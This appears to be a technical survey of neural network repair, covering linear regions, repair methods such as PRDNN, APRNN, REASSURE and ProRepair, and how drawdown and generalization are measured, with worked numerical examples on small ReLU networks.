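# Drawdown, locality and generalization of repaired neural networks

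## What it means to repair a neural network

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it gives correct outputs on inputs it used to get wrong. These errors are usually discovered after training, for example when a tester finds photographs that an image classifier mislabels, or when a verifier (a program that either proves a property of a network or finds a counterexample) finds a flight situation in which a collision-avoidance network gives dangerous advice. The original network is called the buggy network, N, and the changed network is called the repaired network, N′. The inputs that the repair must fix make up the repair set.

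Fixing the repair set is easier than controlling what the repair does to other inputs. Most weights in a network help compute its output on many inputs, so a change that corrects one picture of a 7 may make it mislabel a picture of a 2 that N labeled correctly. Researchers call this drawdown. A repair may also improve the network on inputs outside the repair set, which is called generalization. Someone who repairs a classifier on a hundred foggy digits, for example, generally hopes that it will do better on foggy digits that nobody collected. A network small enough to compute by hand shows how a repair can affect inputs outside the repair set.

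### Networks, ReLU and linear regions

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer normally outputs the sums directly. Training sets the weights and biases.

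Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, work with a network that has one input x, one output y and three ReLU neurons, here named a, b and c:

- a = ReLU(−x)
- b = ReLU(x − 2)
- c = ReLU(0.5x)
- y = 0.5a − 0.5b + c − 0.5

At x = 4, for instance, a is 0 while b and c are both 2, so y = 0.5. Between −2 and 4 the network behaves in three different ways, depending on which neurons are on:

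| Inputs | Neurons switched on | Output y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 to 0 | a | −0.5x − 0.5 |
| 0 to 2 | c | 0.5x − 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | b and c | 0.5 |

Each row is a linear region, a set of inputs that switch on the same neurons, so the network is a single affine function on it (here, a straight line). The network's graph is three straight segments that meet at x = 0 and x = 2. With more input variables, the regions are polytopes (convex bodies with flat sides), and the network is still affine on each one. A deep network can have an enormous number of these regions.

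Suppose that y should lie between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = −1.5 and x = −0.5, where the network gives 0.25 and −0.25. Tao and colleagues repair it by raising the x-to-a weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2. The two outputs become 0.1 and −0.1. But the output bias affects every output, so y also rises from 0.5 to 0.8 at x = 3, which is outside the repair set. In a classifier, such a shift may be harmless because it matters only if it changes which class scores highest, but the repair set does not rule out that change.

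Weights also determine where the regions lie. Neuron b switches on at x = 2 because x − 2 turns positive there. If the weight on x were 2 instead of 1, b would be ReLU(2x − 2) and would switch on at x = 1. So the same weight controls both the slope of a segment and where it starts. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) calls this coupling and says it makes exact repairs hard to compute, because a fixed input can cross from one region into another as a weight varies, and the output is then no longer linear in the weight. Finding an exact repair is NP-hard even when only one layer may change.

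### Point and region specifications

A repair needs a specification that states precisely which outputs are correct for which inputs. In point repair, the specification is a finite list of inputs, each with its own set of allowed outputs. In region repair, it covers whole regions of the input space, such as boxes or line segments, and each of the infinitely many inputs inside must get an allowed output. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a clean image of a digit and the same image under fog. The straight line between the two contains the digit under every intermediate amount of fog, and a region specification can require the same label for every image on that line. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* that a box whose lower and upper bounds coincide is a single point, so point repair is a special case of region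 repair.

Repairing the corners of a region is enough when the region lies inside one linear region of the network, but it can fail when the region spans several. In the small network, the interval from −1.5 to −0.5 lies inside one linear region, so the graph there is a straight segment, which can't leave a band that contains both its ends. The interval from 1.5 to 3 crosses a boundary between linear regions at x = 2. Tao and colleagues required outputs between 0 and 0.4 on this interval and repaired only the endpoints, where the outputs became about 0.35 and 0.4, but the output peaked at 0.532 at x = 2. Several provable repair methods deal with this by either splitting the region along the boundaries between linear regions or changing the network until the whole region falls inside one.

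For a classifier, the allowed outputs can be described by linear inequalities. The network has one output per class, and the class with the highest output is the label. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a two-class network that turns the input (3, 4) into the outputs −2 and 2, which means label 2. Requiring a ten-class digit classifier to label an image "7" means requiring the output for 7 to exceed each of the outputs for the other nine digits. Each comparison is a linear inequality, such as y₇ − y₀ > 0, and with n classes there are n − 1 of them (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*).

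If the requirements are linear inequalities on the outputs, and the outputs depend linearly on the weights that the repair may change, then finding the repair is a linear program, the minimization of a linear quantity under linear constraints, for which fast standard solvers exist. Some reasonable requirements can't be written as a list of inequalities that must all hold together. For example, one safety rule for aircraft networks accepts either of two advisories. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead required, at each point they checked, whichever of the two advisories the buggy network already scored higher, which is stricter than the rule itself.

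### Four demands, and why one of them is trivial

Sotoudeh and Thakur judge a repair by four criteria. Efficacy means the repaired network N′ is correct on everything in the repair set. Generalization means N′ is also correct on inputs similar to those in the repair set. Locality means N′ behaves like the original network N on inputs dissimilar to those in the repair set. Efficiency means the repair doesn't take too long to compute.

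Later work has mostly kept this list but varied the third item. Tao and colleagues require low drawdown, which is weaker than locality because the outputs of N′ may differ from those of N on unrelated inputs, as long as accuracy there does not fall much. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, set a stronger requirement. The output must stay exactly the same on every linear region that does not touch the repaired one, and a neighboring region that was correct before must remain correct.

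Efficacy alone is worth very little, because a lookup table achieves it. Tao and colleagues built one as a baseline. It stores the listed inputs with their corrected answers, and the stored answer overrides the network whenever an incoming input exactly matches an entry. For each of three digit classifiers, this repair took under a second and gave perfect efficacy, 0% drawdown and 0% generalization. Their version for regions uses a solver to check whether the incoming input falls inside a listed region. It also had no drawdown and no generalization, but the check slows the network down.

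The lookup table satisfies efficacy and locality perfectly, and for listed points it takes about as little computation as a repair can. But it can't help with an image that differs from a stored one by a single pixel. Changing weights risks drawdown, so there is little reason to prefer a method that does this to a table unless it offers some generalization. However, "similar" and "dissimilar" have no agreed mathematical definition here, so researchers define them in experiments by choosing the test sets.

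### What the repair methods change

Fu and Li sort repair methods into retraining or fine-tuning, direct changes to weights, and extensions of the network's architecture. *PRUNE* (2025) divides them similarly, with patching networks as the third group. The families below are a slightly finer version of the same division.

Retraining starts training over with the failing inputs added to the original data, so every weight can change. This takes a lot of computation, and the original data may be private or lost. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) reports that retraining also does not always correct the defects. Fine-tuning takes less computation. It starts from the trained weights and uses a small set of newly found failures to continue gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error. It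 can change all the weights or only those of a chosen layer.

Fine-tuning on a few failures is risky because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on seventeen sums that involved adding one, until it got them right, and then on seventeen sums that involved adding two. After a single round on the second set, it could no longer answer the first set correctly. This happens because the same weights serve old and new examples. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the error on the examples at hand, so when a repair set contains only failures, nothing in the training corrects the weights if the old answers start to go wrong.

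Minimal modification is the search for the smallest change to the weights that corrects the listed inputs. Goldberger and colleagues hold the inputs fixed, treat the changes to one layer's weights as the unknowns, and use a verifier to find a solution within a given size limit. They then tighten the limit and repeat the search. The architecture does not change. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extends the approach to changes in several layers.

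Layer-LP repair finds the new weights by linear programming. PRDNN, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, first removes the coupling described above by making two copies of the network, one that determines which neurons are on and one that computes the values. It then changes one layer of the value copy, which leaves the regions where they were. The result is no longer an ordinary network, and a naive implementation doubles the network's size. APRNN, by Tao and colleagues, keeps the original architecture. It changes the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and the later ones, and it can repeat this at several layers when an input region has to fit inside a single linear region. PRoViT, by Nawas and colleagues, repairs vision transformers, which classify images by processing them as sequences of patches. It changes only the last layer, and only the weights and biases there that belong to labels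 in the repair set.

Patch repair leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds new parts. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, adds a network that is active almost only on the linear region containing the failure, and sums its output with the original output. Tao and colleagues calculate that for a digit classifier with 89,610 parameters, each repaired region adds another 164,851. PatchPro, the method in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), attaches patch modules to the network to repair whole neighborhoods of inputs.

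Finally, ProRepair, by Ma and colleagues, uses verifier-guided retraining. It treats a classifier as early layers that extract features from the input and later layers that turn those features into a label. While layer-LP methods mostly alter the later layers, ProRepair trains the early ones so that the features of a failing input land in a box that the unchanged later layers map to the correct output. A verifier checks the result, and where it cannot confirm that a region is safe, ProRepair splits the region and continues on the pieces.

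### The usual test material

Repair experiments often reuse a few datasets and networks. MNIST contains 784-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. MNIST-C contains the test images with artificial corruptions such as fog. One of the small networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired got 96.5% of the clean test digits right and 19.5% of the foggy ones. The two datasets suit repair experiments well because researchers can measure generalization on foggy digits outside the repair set and drawdown on clean digits.

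ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and its 50,000 validation images are the standard test for image classifiers. The Natural Adversarial Examples are 7,500 unaltered photographs that modern ImageNet classifiers commonly get wrong. For example, the classifier SqueezeNet labeled a fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence. Unlike fogged digits, these photographs have no flaw in common, so Sotoudeh and Thakur could not assemble a generalization set for them and measured only efficacy, drawdown and running time.

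ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft and score five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. N₂,₉, the network that appears most often in repair experiments, has seven layers and 13,350 parameters, which is tiny compared with image classifiers. The networks must satisfy safety rules that cover whole regions of inputs. Ma and colleagues give the example that the advisory should be "Clear-of-Conflict" whenever the other aircraft is farther away than a set distance and slower than a set speed.

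## How damage and generalization are measured

The term drawdown comes from research on model editing, which corrects a trained network one prediction at a time. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and made 1,000 separate edits to it. For each edit, they assigned a random label (usually a wrong one) to a test image and adjusted the weights by gradient descent until the network gave that label. They defined drawdown as the mean absolute difference between the classification error on the whole test set before and after an edit. With plain gradient descent, drawdown was 3.8%, so changing the network's answer for one image changed the number of errors on the 10,000 test images by about 380 on average, compared with about 630 errors before editing.

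Because this definition takes absolute values, an edit that lowers the error by one point and another that raises it by one point have an average drawdown of one point, not zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur kept the word in 2021 but changed the quantity. They repair many inputs at once, so they have one repaired network to test instead of a thousand, and they keep the sign:

- Drawdown is the accuracy of N minus the accuracy of N′ on the drawdown set, which contains inputs unlike those in the repair set.
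- Generalization is the accuracy of N′ minus the accuracy of N on the generalization set, which contains inputs that resemble the repair set but are not in it.

Drawdown and generalization are both changes in accuracy, signed so that low drawdown and high generalization are good. Tao and colleagues use the same formulas. Papers usually print the results with a percent sign, but the unit is percentage points. Drawdown can also be negative. When Tao and colleagues repaired foggy, rotated images of the digit 8, drawdown was −0.07%, meaning N′ got seven more of the 10,000 clean test digits right than N did.

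Sinitsin and colleagues also defined a stricter measure of locality, the share of a control set that the edited network labels differently from the original. It counts changes from one wrong label to another, which do not affect accuracy.

### Drawdown is a net figure

A repair usually breaks some inputs in the drawdown set and happens to fix others, and drawdown is the difference between the two. Suppose that N is right on a share a of the set. The break rate b is the share of those inputs that become wrong, and the repair rate r is the share of formerly wrong inputs that become right. Broken inputs then make up a·b of the whole set and fixed inputs make up (1 − a)·r. The accuracy of N′ is a − a·b + (1 − a)·r, so drawdown is

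D = a·b − (1 − a)·r.

If N is 96.5% accurate on a drawdown set of 10,000 images, it gets 9,650 right. If the repair breaks 300 of these and fixes 200 of the other 350, N′ gets 9,550 right and drawdown is 1.0 percentage point. But the break rate is 300 out of 9,650, or 3.1%, about three times as large.

Other break rates would give the same drawdown. To lose one point of accuracy, the repair must have broken 100 images if it fixed none of the 350 wrong ones, and 450 if it fixed all of them. The gap between these extremes is the number of images that N got wrong. Drawdown is therefore a fairly good guide to breakage when N was very accurate on the set. If N was right on every image, drawdown equals the break rate (D = b). For a mediocre classifier, drawdown can be almost useless as a guide to breakage.

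In *NEURECOVER*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) retrained an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier after adding newly found failures to its training data. Test accuracy rose from 74.58% to 76.03%, so drawdown was about −1.5 points. Despite this overall improvement, the break rate was 11.1%, against a repair rate of 38.1%. Of the 10,000 test images, roughly 825 went from right to wrong and 970 from wrong to right. Much of this change probably came from retraining from scratch, since two networks trained separately tend to disagree about borderline images.

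Whether such a trade is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for. Tokui and colleagues have in mind engineers who must examine each failure and explain to others why it is tolerable. Every newly broken input adds to that work, even if the total number of failures falls.

The break rate and the repair rate can't be subtracted directly, because they are shares of groups of very different sizes. At 96.5% accuracy, one percentage point of break rate is about 97 images in 10,000, while one percentage point of repair rate is 3.5 images. With a break rate of 1%, the repair rate would have to be nearly 28% to keep accuracy unchanged.

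The meaning of a break rate also depends on which inputs it covers. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) uses the same two names for rates on much smaller sets. Its tool, Arachne, searches for new values for a few weights in the last layer. It scores each candidate partly by how many of the known failures it fixes and partly by how many of 200 correctly classified training images stay correct. Sohn and colleagues computed the break rate on the same 200 images. Because the search favors candidates that keep these images correct, they will tend to stay correct, and a low break rate on them is weak evidence about other images. When Arachne repaired a CIFAR-10 classifier that had labeled some cats as dogs, the average break rate rounded to 0.00, but counts over the full training and test data showed that a number of dogs were newly misclassified. Tokui and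 colleagues avoid this problem by computing both rates on test images that the repair never used.

### Measures that compare outputs instead of labels

A repair can change a network's outputs substantially without changing any predicted label, and therefore without changing accuracy. For REASSURE, the patch repair method, Fu and Li therefore also report the norm difference, which is the average distance between the outputs of N and N′ over a set of inputs. They measure distance by either the largest change in any single output (the L∞ norm) or the Euclidean distance (the L₂ norm). These distances have maximum values of 1 and √2, respectively, which they reach when N gives all its probability to one class and N′ gives all of it to another.

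The norm difference on the patch area is the same average over points sampled in or near the regions that the repair targets. Fu and Li interpret it inconsistently. They define it as the measure of locality, but in their results they cite the plain norm difference, computed on ordinary data, as evidence of locality and treat the patch-area figure as evidence that the repair was minimal. The second reading makes more sense, because a repair has to change outputs in the patch area, so a large difference there doesn't show that it disturbed anything else. For example, after REASSURE repaired 100 digits, the average L∞ difference was 0.0011 on the training and test data and 0.2540 near the repaired points, but the latter figure has little to do with locality.

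Fu and Li's third measure, the negative side effect, is the percentage of correct linear regions outside the patch area that the repair makes incorrect. It counts all regions equally, regardless of size, and covers only enumerated regions. In their experiment on a small collision-avoidance network, these were 79 regions covered by one safety rule. One PRDNN repair had a negative side effect of 0% on them, while the network's accuracy on its training data fell from 97.9% to 85.6%.

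The training data for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks are not available, and there are no correct labels. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the original network N as the reference instead. It compares the repaired network N′ with N on a large grid of inputs, leaving out the counterexamples the repair was meant to change, and reports the accuracy and the mean absolute error of the scores. "Accuracy" here means agreement with N, so 99% accuracy would mean that the two networks choose different advisories on 1% of these inputs, whether or not N was right.

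Tao and colleagues instead count an output as correct if it obeys the safety rules. Their drawdown set contains only points at which N obeys the rules, and property drawdown is the percentage of these at which N′ does not. Their generalization set contains only points at which N violates the rules, and property generalization is the percentage of these at which N′ obeys them. Despite their names, these are a break rate and a repair rate, so fixed points do not offset broken ones. APRNN's property drawdown of 0.60% on a drawdown set of 283,772,487 points means about 1.7 million new violations. Property drawdown does not count changes that the rules permit, such as a switch from one allowed advisory to another, even though the aircraft would then fly differently.

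### Three scales for generalization

Sotoudeh and Thakur report generalization as a gain in percentage points. Ma and colleagues, who developed ProRepair, report it as the share of the generalization set that the repaired network gets right. Comparing the two numbers directly makes ProRepair look better than it is.

Let g be the accuracy on the generalization set before the repair and g′ the accuracy after it. The gain is g′ − g, so adding g to the gain gives the final accuracy. The fraction of the possible improvement that the repair achieved, (g′ − g)/(1 − g), is often useful too. The table applies these formulas to three results on handwritten digits. The last row is for MNIST-C's "identity" category, whose images are uncorrupted.

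| Repair | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRDNN, fog | 19.5% | 65.5% | 46.0 | 57% |
| ProRepair, fog | 23.2% | 81.9% | 58.7 | 76% |
| ProRepair, identity | 96.3% | 97.1% | 0.7 | 20% |

ProRepair's fog result is still higher than PRDNN's after conversion, but the lead is 13 points of gain, not the 36 that the unconverted figures (81.9 and 46) suggest. Conversion puts the results in the same units, but the comparison is still not fair because the two experiments used different networks and repair sets.

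Accuracy after repair means little without the accuracy before it. Ma and colleagues tested one of their digit classifiers on 15 corruption types, and the unrepaired network averaged 75.26%. After repair with REASSURE, which behaved almost exactly like a lookup table in their experiments, the average was 75.39%. The repair gained only 0.13 percentage points, although the final figure looks like respectable generalization on their scale.

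Gains in percentage points have the opposite weakness, because a network that starts at 96.3% can't gain more than 3.7 points however good the repair is. The share of possible gain corrects for that. All three scales agree when the generalization set contains only failures, because then g is zero. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's aircraft experiment, N was wrong on all 5,466 points in the generalization set and N′ was right on 5,176 of them, which is 94.7% on all three scales.

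Generalization is also a net figure. A repair can make the network misclassify a foggy digit that N got right, and such cases are subtracted from the gain. The share of possible gain is therefore never higher than the repair rate on the generalization set, and it is lower if the repair caused any new errors there.

Drawdown figures need similar care. Ma and colleagues report accuracy on clean images before and after the repair, so the reader has to subtract to get the drawdown. For the fog repair in the table, accuracy fell from 96.29% to 94.54%, a drawdown of 1.75 points. On ImageNet, Tao and colleagues report both top-1 accuracy, where the right class must score highest, and top-5 accuracy, where it only has to be among the five highest. One of their repairs of the classifier ResNet152 had a drawdown of 1.33 points in top-1 accuracy and 0.66 points in top-5 accuracy.

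### What a finite test set can show

In the same aircraft experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that PRDNN's repair broke none of the 5,466 points in the drawdown set, all of which N had handled correctly. The true break rate, p, could still be above zero. If the points are independent random draws, the chance of seeing no breaks is (1 − p)⁵⁴⁶⁶, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.055%, or one input in 1,800. So, with 95% confidence, the break rate is below about 0.055%. For any reasonably large test without a break, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of points.

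The calculation assumes that the points are independent, which is doubtful here. Sotoudeh and Thakur took the generalization points from twelve randomly selected two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space, and describe the drawdown points as "similarly" sampled. Neighboring points in a slice may lie in the same linear region, where they often pass or fail together, so 5,466 such points can carry much less information than 5,466 independent ones. In the extreme case where the drawdown points also came from twelve slices and every slice passed or failed as a whole, the experiment would amount to twelve observations, and the same calculation would give a bound of 22%. The right figure is somewhere between 0.055% and 22%, and the published description isn't detailed enough to determine where.

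Even with independent points, the bound applies only to the distribution the researchers sampled. Real aircraft encounters are not spread evenly over the input space. If many of them fall in a region that the sampling rarely reached, the break rate in use could be far higher than the bound. A larger sample from the same distribution doesn't fix this. With nearly 284 million points, random error in Tao and colleagues' property drawdown is negligible, but 0.60% is still an average over the points they chose.

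For image classifiers, the more common problem is too few images. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the drawdown of SqueezeNet on about 500 photographs, so one point of drawdown is a net loss of five photographs. As a rough rule, the standard error of drawdown is the square root of the number broken plus the number fixed, divided by the size of the set. If a repair breaks ten of 500 photographs and fixes five, drawdown is 1.0 point with a standard error of about 0.8. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly −0.5 to 2.5 points, which is consistent with either mild damage or none. In the earlier example with 10,000 images, drawdown was also 1.0 point, but the interval is only about 0.6 to 1.4. It would help if papers reported both counts, because the standard error can't be calculated from drawdown alone.

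The SqueezeNet figures are also probably somewhat too favorable because of a selection effect. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the repair on each of ten layers and listed the result for the layer with the lowest drawdown on these same 500 photographs. The lowest of several noisy measurements is likely to be low partly by luck. Choosing the layer on one half of the photographs and measuring drawdown on the other half would have removed this bias, but the test set would have been even smaller.

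### Who decides which inputs are similar

Researchers who propose a repair method usually also choose its test sets, and the tests they call generalization vary widely in difficulty. Tao and colleagues used several kinds. In one experiment they repaired a network on 100 foggy digits and tested it on 9,000 other foggy digits, which changed the handwriting but kept the same corruption. In another they repaired a network on 50 foggy ImageNet photographs and tested it on the same 50 photographs with thinner or thicker fog. These test images are much closer to the repair images, because the repair already used the right answer for each scene. For the rotated 8s they used both kinds of generalization set, one with other people's foggy 8s and one with finer rotations of the same five images.

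All of these choices are reasonable. Someone who repairs a camera system, for example, may well care most about the same road sign in slightly different weather. But 23% generalization to new fog levels means something different from 23% generalization to new images, so readers need to know which inputs were tested to interpret the figure.

Tao and colleagues, like Sotoudeh and Thakur, used no generalization set for the Natural Adversarial Examples, because the photographs have no flaw in common. A baseline in Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment gives some indirect support for this view. It fine-tuned one layer on three quarters of the repair set and stopped as soon as accuracy on the remaining quarter began to drop. With all 752 photographs, accuracy on the repair set rose only from 18.6% to about 19%, though a better method might have found something the photographs have in common.

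Sinitsin and colleagues tested generalization on these photographs. For each of 1,000 photographs, they found the test image whose internal features in the classifier InceptionV3 were closest to it. They then edited their network on five altered versions of the first image and checked how often it gave the edited label to five altered versions of the second. It did so 86.7% of the time for one variant of their method and 85.9% for another. This spread of the label is generalization if both images show the same kind of animal. If the second shows a different animal that merely looks similar, the spread is drawdown, but the score still counts it as success.

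Measuring drawdown also involves choices. For fog repairs, the drawdown set normally consists of clean digits, so a repair that ruined accuracy on blurred or tilted digits could still have a drawdown of zero. An average over all classes can also hide concentrated damage. Sinitsin and colleagues found that edits to an ordinarily trained network did the most harm to images from the edited image's original class. If a drawdown of one point fell entirely on one of ten equally common classes, that class would lose ten points. Before repairing SqueezeNet, Sotoudeh and Thakur removed all of its outputs except those for nine classes. The repaired network could not mistake a photograph for any of the other 991 classes, so its drawdown is hard to compare with that of a full ImageNet classifier.

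A more basic requirement is to keep the repair set out of the drawdown set. Fu and Li took their failing digits from the MNIST test set and reported accuracy on that test set. After REASSURE repaired 100 of them, accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so a lookup table that corrected only those 100 would have produced the same rise.

Fu and Li also define similarity without relying on chosen images. If two failing inputs lie in the same linear region, repairing one should also fix the other. This definition is precise enough for proofs, and REASSURE satisfies it by construction because it repairs the whole region around each failing input. But an image classifier's linear regions are small compared with the differences between photographs or handwritten digits. When Tao and colleagues tested REASSURE on foggy digits outside the repair set, its generalization was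 0%.

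## Proofs about behavior outside the repair set

A test set can show what a repair did to a sample of inputs, but covering all the others requires a proof. Researchers have tried to prove limits on how much the weights change and on which inputs get a different output. PRDNN comes with a proof about weights, and REASSURE comes with one about inputs.

### The decoupled network

Sotoudeh and Thakur's PRDNN uses two copies of the buggy network N, which together form a decoupled network. The activation channel determines which neurons are on, and the value channel computes the output. An input first goes through the activation channel, which works like the original network. The same input then goes through the value channel, where each neuron outputs its weighted sum, even if negative, when the corresponding neuron in the activation channel is on, and zero when it is off. As long as both copies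 have the original weights, the decoupled network computes the same function as N.

The repair changes one layer of the value channel and nothing else. For a fixed input x, the layers before the changed one output the same numbers as before. The changed layer multiplies those numbers by the new weights and adds up the results, so its sums are linear in the weights. Each later neuron either passes its sum along or outputs zero, and the activation channel has already settled which. The later layers therefore only multiply by constants and add, and the output is

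N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)·Δ.

Here Δ lists the changes to the layer's weights, and J(x) is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights. The formula is exact in the decoupled network for a Δ of any size, whereas in an ordinary network it is an approximation that gets worse as Δ grows. It would fail if two layers of the value channel changed at once, because the output would contain products of unknown weights.

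Sotoudeh and Thakur extend the construction, and with it point repair, to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. In these networks, the value neuron follows the tangent line to the activation function at its twin's sum.

Putting the formula into the specification gives a linear program with one unknown for each weight in the layer and one constraint for each inequality. The solver minimizes either the sum of the absolute weight changes (the ℓ1 norm) or the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm). Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the solution is the smallest change to that layer of the value channel that satisfies the specification, and that if the program has no solution, no change to that layer can satisfy it. They also prove that the method runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

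### A minimal repair worked to the end

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method on a network with one input x between −1 and 2, one output y and three ReLU neurons. The neuron h₁ is on only for negative x and plays no part in the repair. For the other inputs, the network is

- h₂ = ReLU(x)
- h₃ = ReLU(x − 1)
- y = −h₂ + h₃

So y falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at −1. The specification requires y to lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where N gives −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where N gives −1.

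The repair may change the first layer. Let Δ₂ be the change to the weight from x to h₂, Δ₃ the change to the weight from x to h₃, and Δ₄ the change to the bias of h₃. Then

- N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂
- N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

Bringing the output at 0.5 down to −0.8 requires Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. Setting Δ₂ = 0.6 also lowers the output at 1.5 by 0.9, from −1 to −1.9, so Δ₃ and Δ₄ together have to raise it by 1.7. A unit of Δ₃ raises it by 1.5 and a unit of Δ₄ by 1, so the smallest repair has Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13, and Δ₄ = 0. This repair has an ℓ1 size of about 1.73 and gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2 at the two points, matching the numbers in the paper.

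The paper's example stops there, but it is easy to work out what the repair does to other inputs:

| Input x | N | N′ | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (repaired) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| just below 1 | −1 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| just above 1 | −1 | −0.47 | +0.53 |
| 1.5 (repaired) | −1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.07 | +1.07 |

The output changes for every positive x, and it changes most at x = 2, which is outside the repair set. Beyond x = 1 the change is about 0.53 times x, so it would keep growing if the network accepted larger inputs.

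The repaired function also has a jump at x = 1. In the original network, h₃ switches on exactly where its sum x − 1 is zero, so the graph has no break. After the repair, the activation channel still switches h₃ on at x = 1, but the value channel now computes 2.13x − 1, which is already 1.13 at that point. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of 1 therefore get outputs about 1.13 apart. (This is why region repair with PRDNN has to list x = 1 twice, once for each side.)

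Copying the new weights into an ordinary network would remove the jump, but it would also undo the repair. The neuron h₃ would switch on at about x = 0.47, and the output at x = 0.5 would be −0.73, outside the allowed range, instead of −0.8.

A different repair would have disturbed the outputs less. Take Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 0.6 and Δ₄ = 0.8. The outputs at the repaired points are again −0.8 and −0.2, but now the whole segment from x = 1 to x = 2 rises by exactly 0.8. The largest change anywhere is 0.8 instead of 1.07, and no repair can do better, since the output at 1.5 has to rise by at least that much. Yet the ℓ1 size of this repair is 2.0, so the linear program prefers the other one. (The alternative is worse in one respect, because its jump at x = 1 is 1.4.)

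So the smallest change to the weights need not be the smallest change in behavior. Because the output is exactly linear in Δ, no output can move by more than the largest entry of J(x) times the ℓ1 norm of Δ. At x = 2 this limit is 2 × 1.73, or about 3.5, more than three times the actual change. The limit varies with the input, and the repair does nothing to keep J(x) small outside the repair set. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that minimality helps ensure locality. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but their theorem does not limit how many outputs change or how much they change across the input space. The same is true of the minimal-modification methods, which also measure the change in weights. APRNN's linear program penalizes changes in the output as well, but only at points of the repair set.

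Without decoupling or a similar restriction, repair is probably much harder than linear programming. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers whether changing at most k parameters can make a network correct on a whole region. He places this problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (one level above NP) if the new values come from a finite grid, and in a corresponding class for real-number arithmetic if they can be any real numbers. These are upper bounds, and he only conjectures that repair is as hard as the hardest problems in those classes.

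### A patch for one linear region

REASSURE adds a patch function h(x) to the output of N. The patch combines an affine correction p(x) with a support function g(x), which is 1 on the linear region A containing the failing input and drops to 0 just outside it.

A list of linear inequalities defines A. For each inequality, let t be the slack, the amount by which x satisfies it, so that t is negative when x violates it. The function

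s(t) = ReLU(γt + 1) − ReLU(γt)

is 1 when t is zero or more, 0 when t is −1/γ or less, and a straight ramp in between. The user chooses the number γ. To get g, REASSURE adds up s(t) for all the inequalities, subtracts the number of inequalities minus one, and applies a ReLU. Inside A every term is 1, so g = 1. If x violates any one inequality by 1/γ or more, that term is 0 and so is g.

A linear program finds the p that minimizes the largest correction on A while keeping N(x) + p(x) an allowed output at every point of A. Since everything involved is affine on A, checking the corners would be enough, but a region in 784 dimensions can have too many corners to list. Fu and Li instead use linear programming duality, which replaces "for every x in A" with a manageable number of extra variables and constraints.

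The complete patch is

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as any correction p gives anywhere in the input domain. Inside A, g is 1 and the formula reduces to h = p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs output zero, so h = 0. In the band between, the formula shrinks p toward zero by K(1 − g) and stops when it reaches zero. The patch consists only of affine functions and ReLUs, so the repaired network is still an ordinary ReLU network, with no jumps.

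Fu and Li's example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

which should lie between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) the two neurons output 1.7 and 0.9, so y = 2.6. Both neurons are on there, and throughout that linear region y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The network has three other linear regions, and all of them obey the rule. Fu and Li give the correction p = −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7 and the output at (1, 1) to exactly 2.

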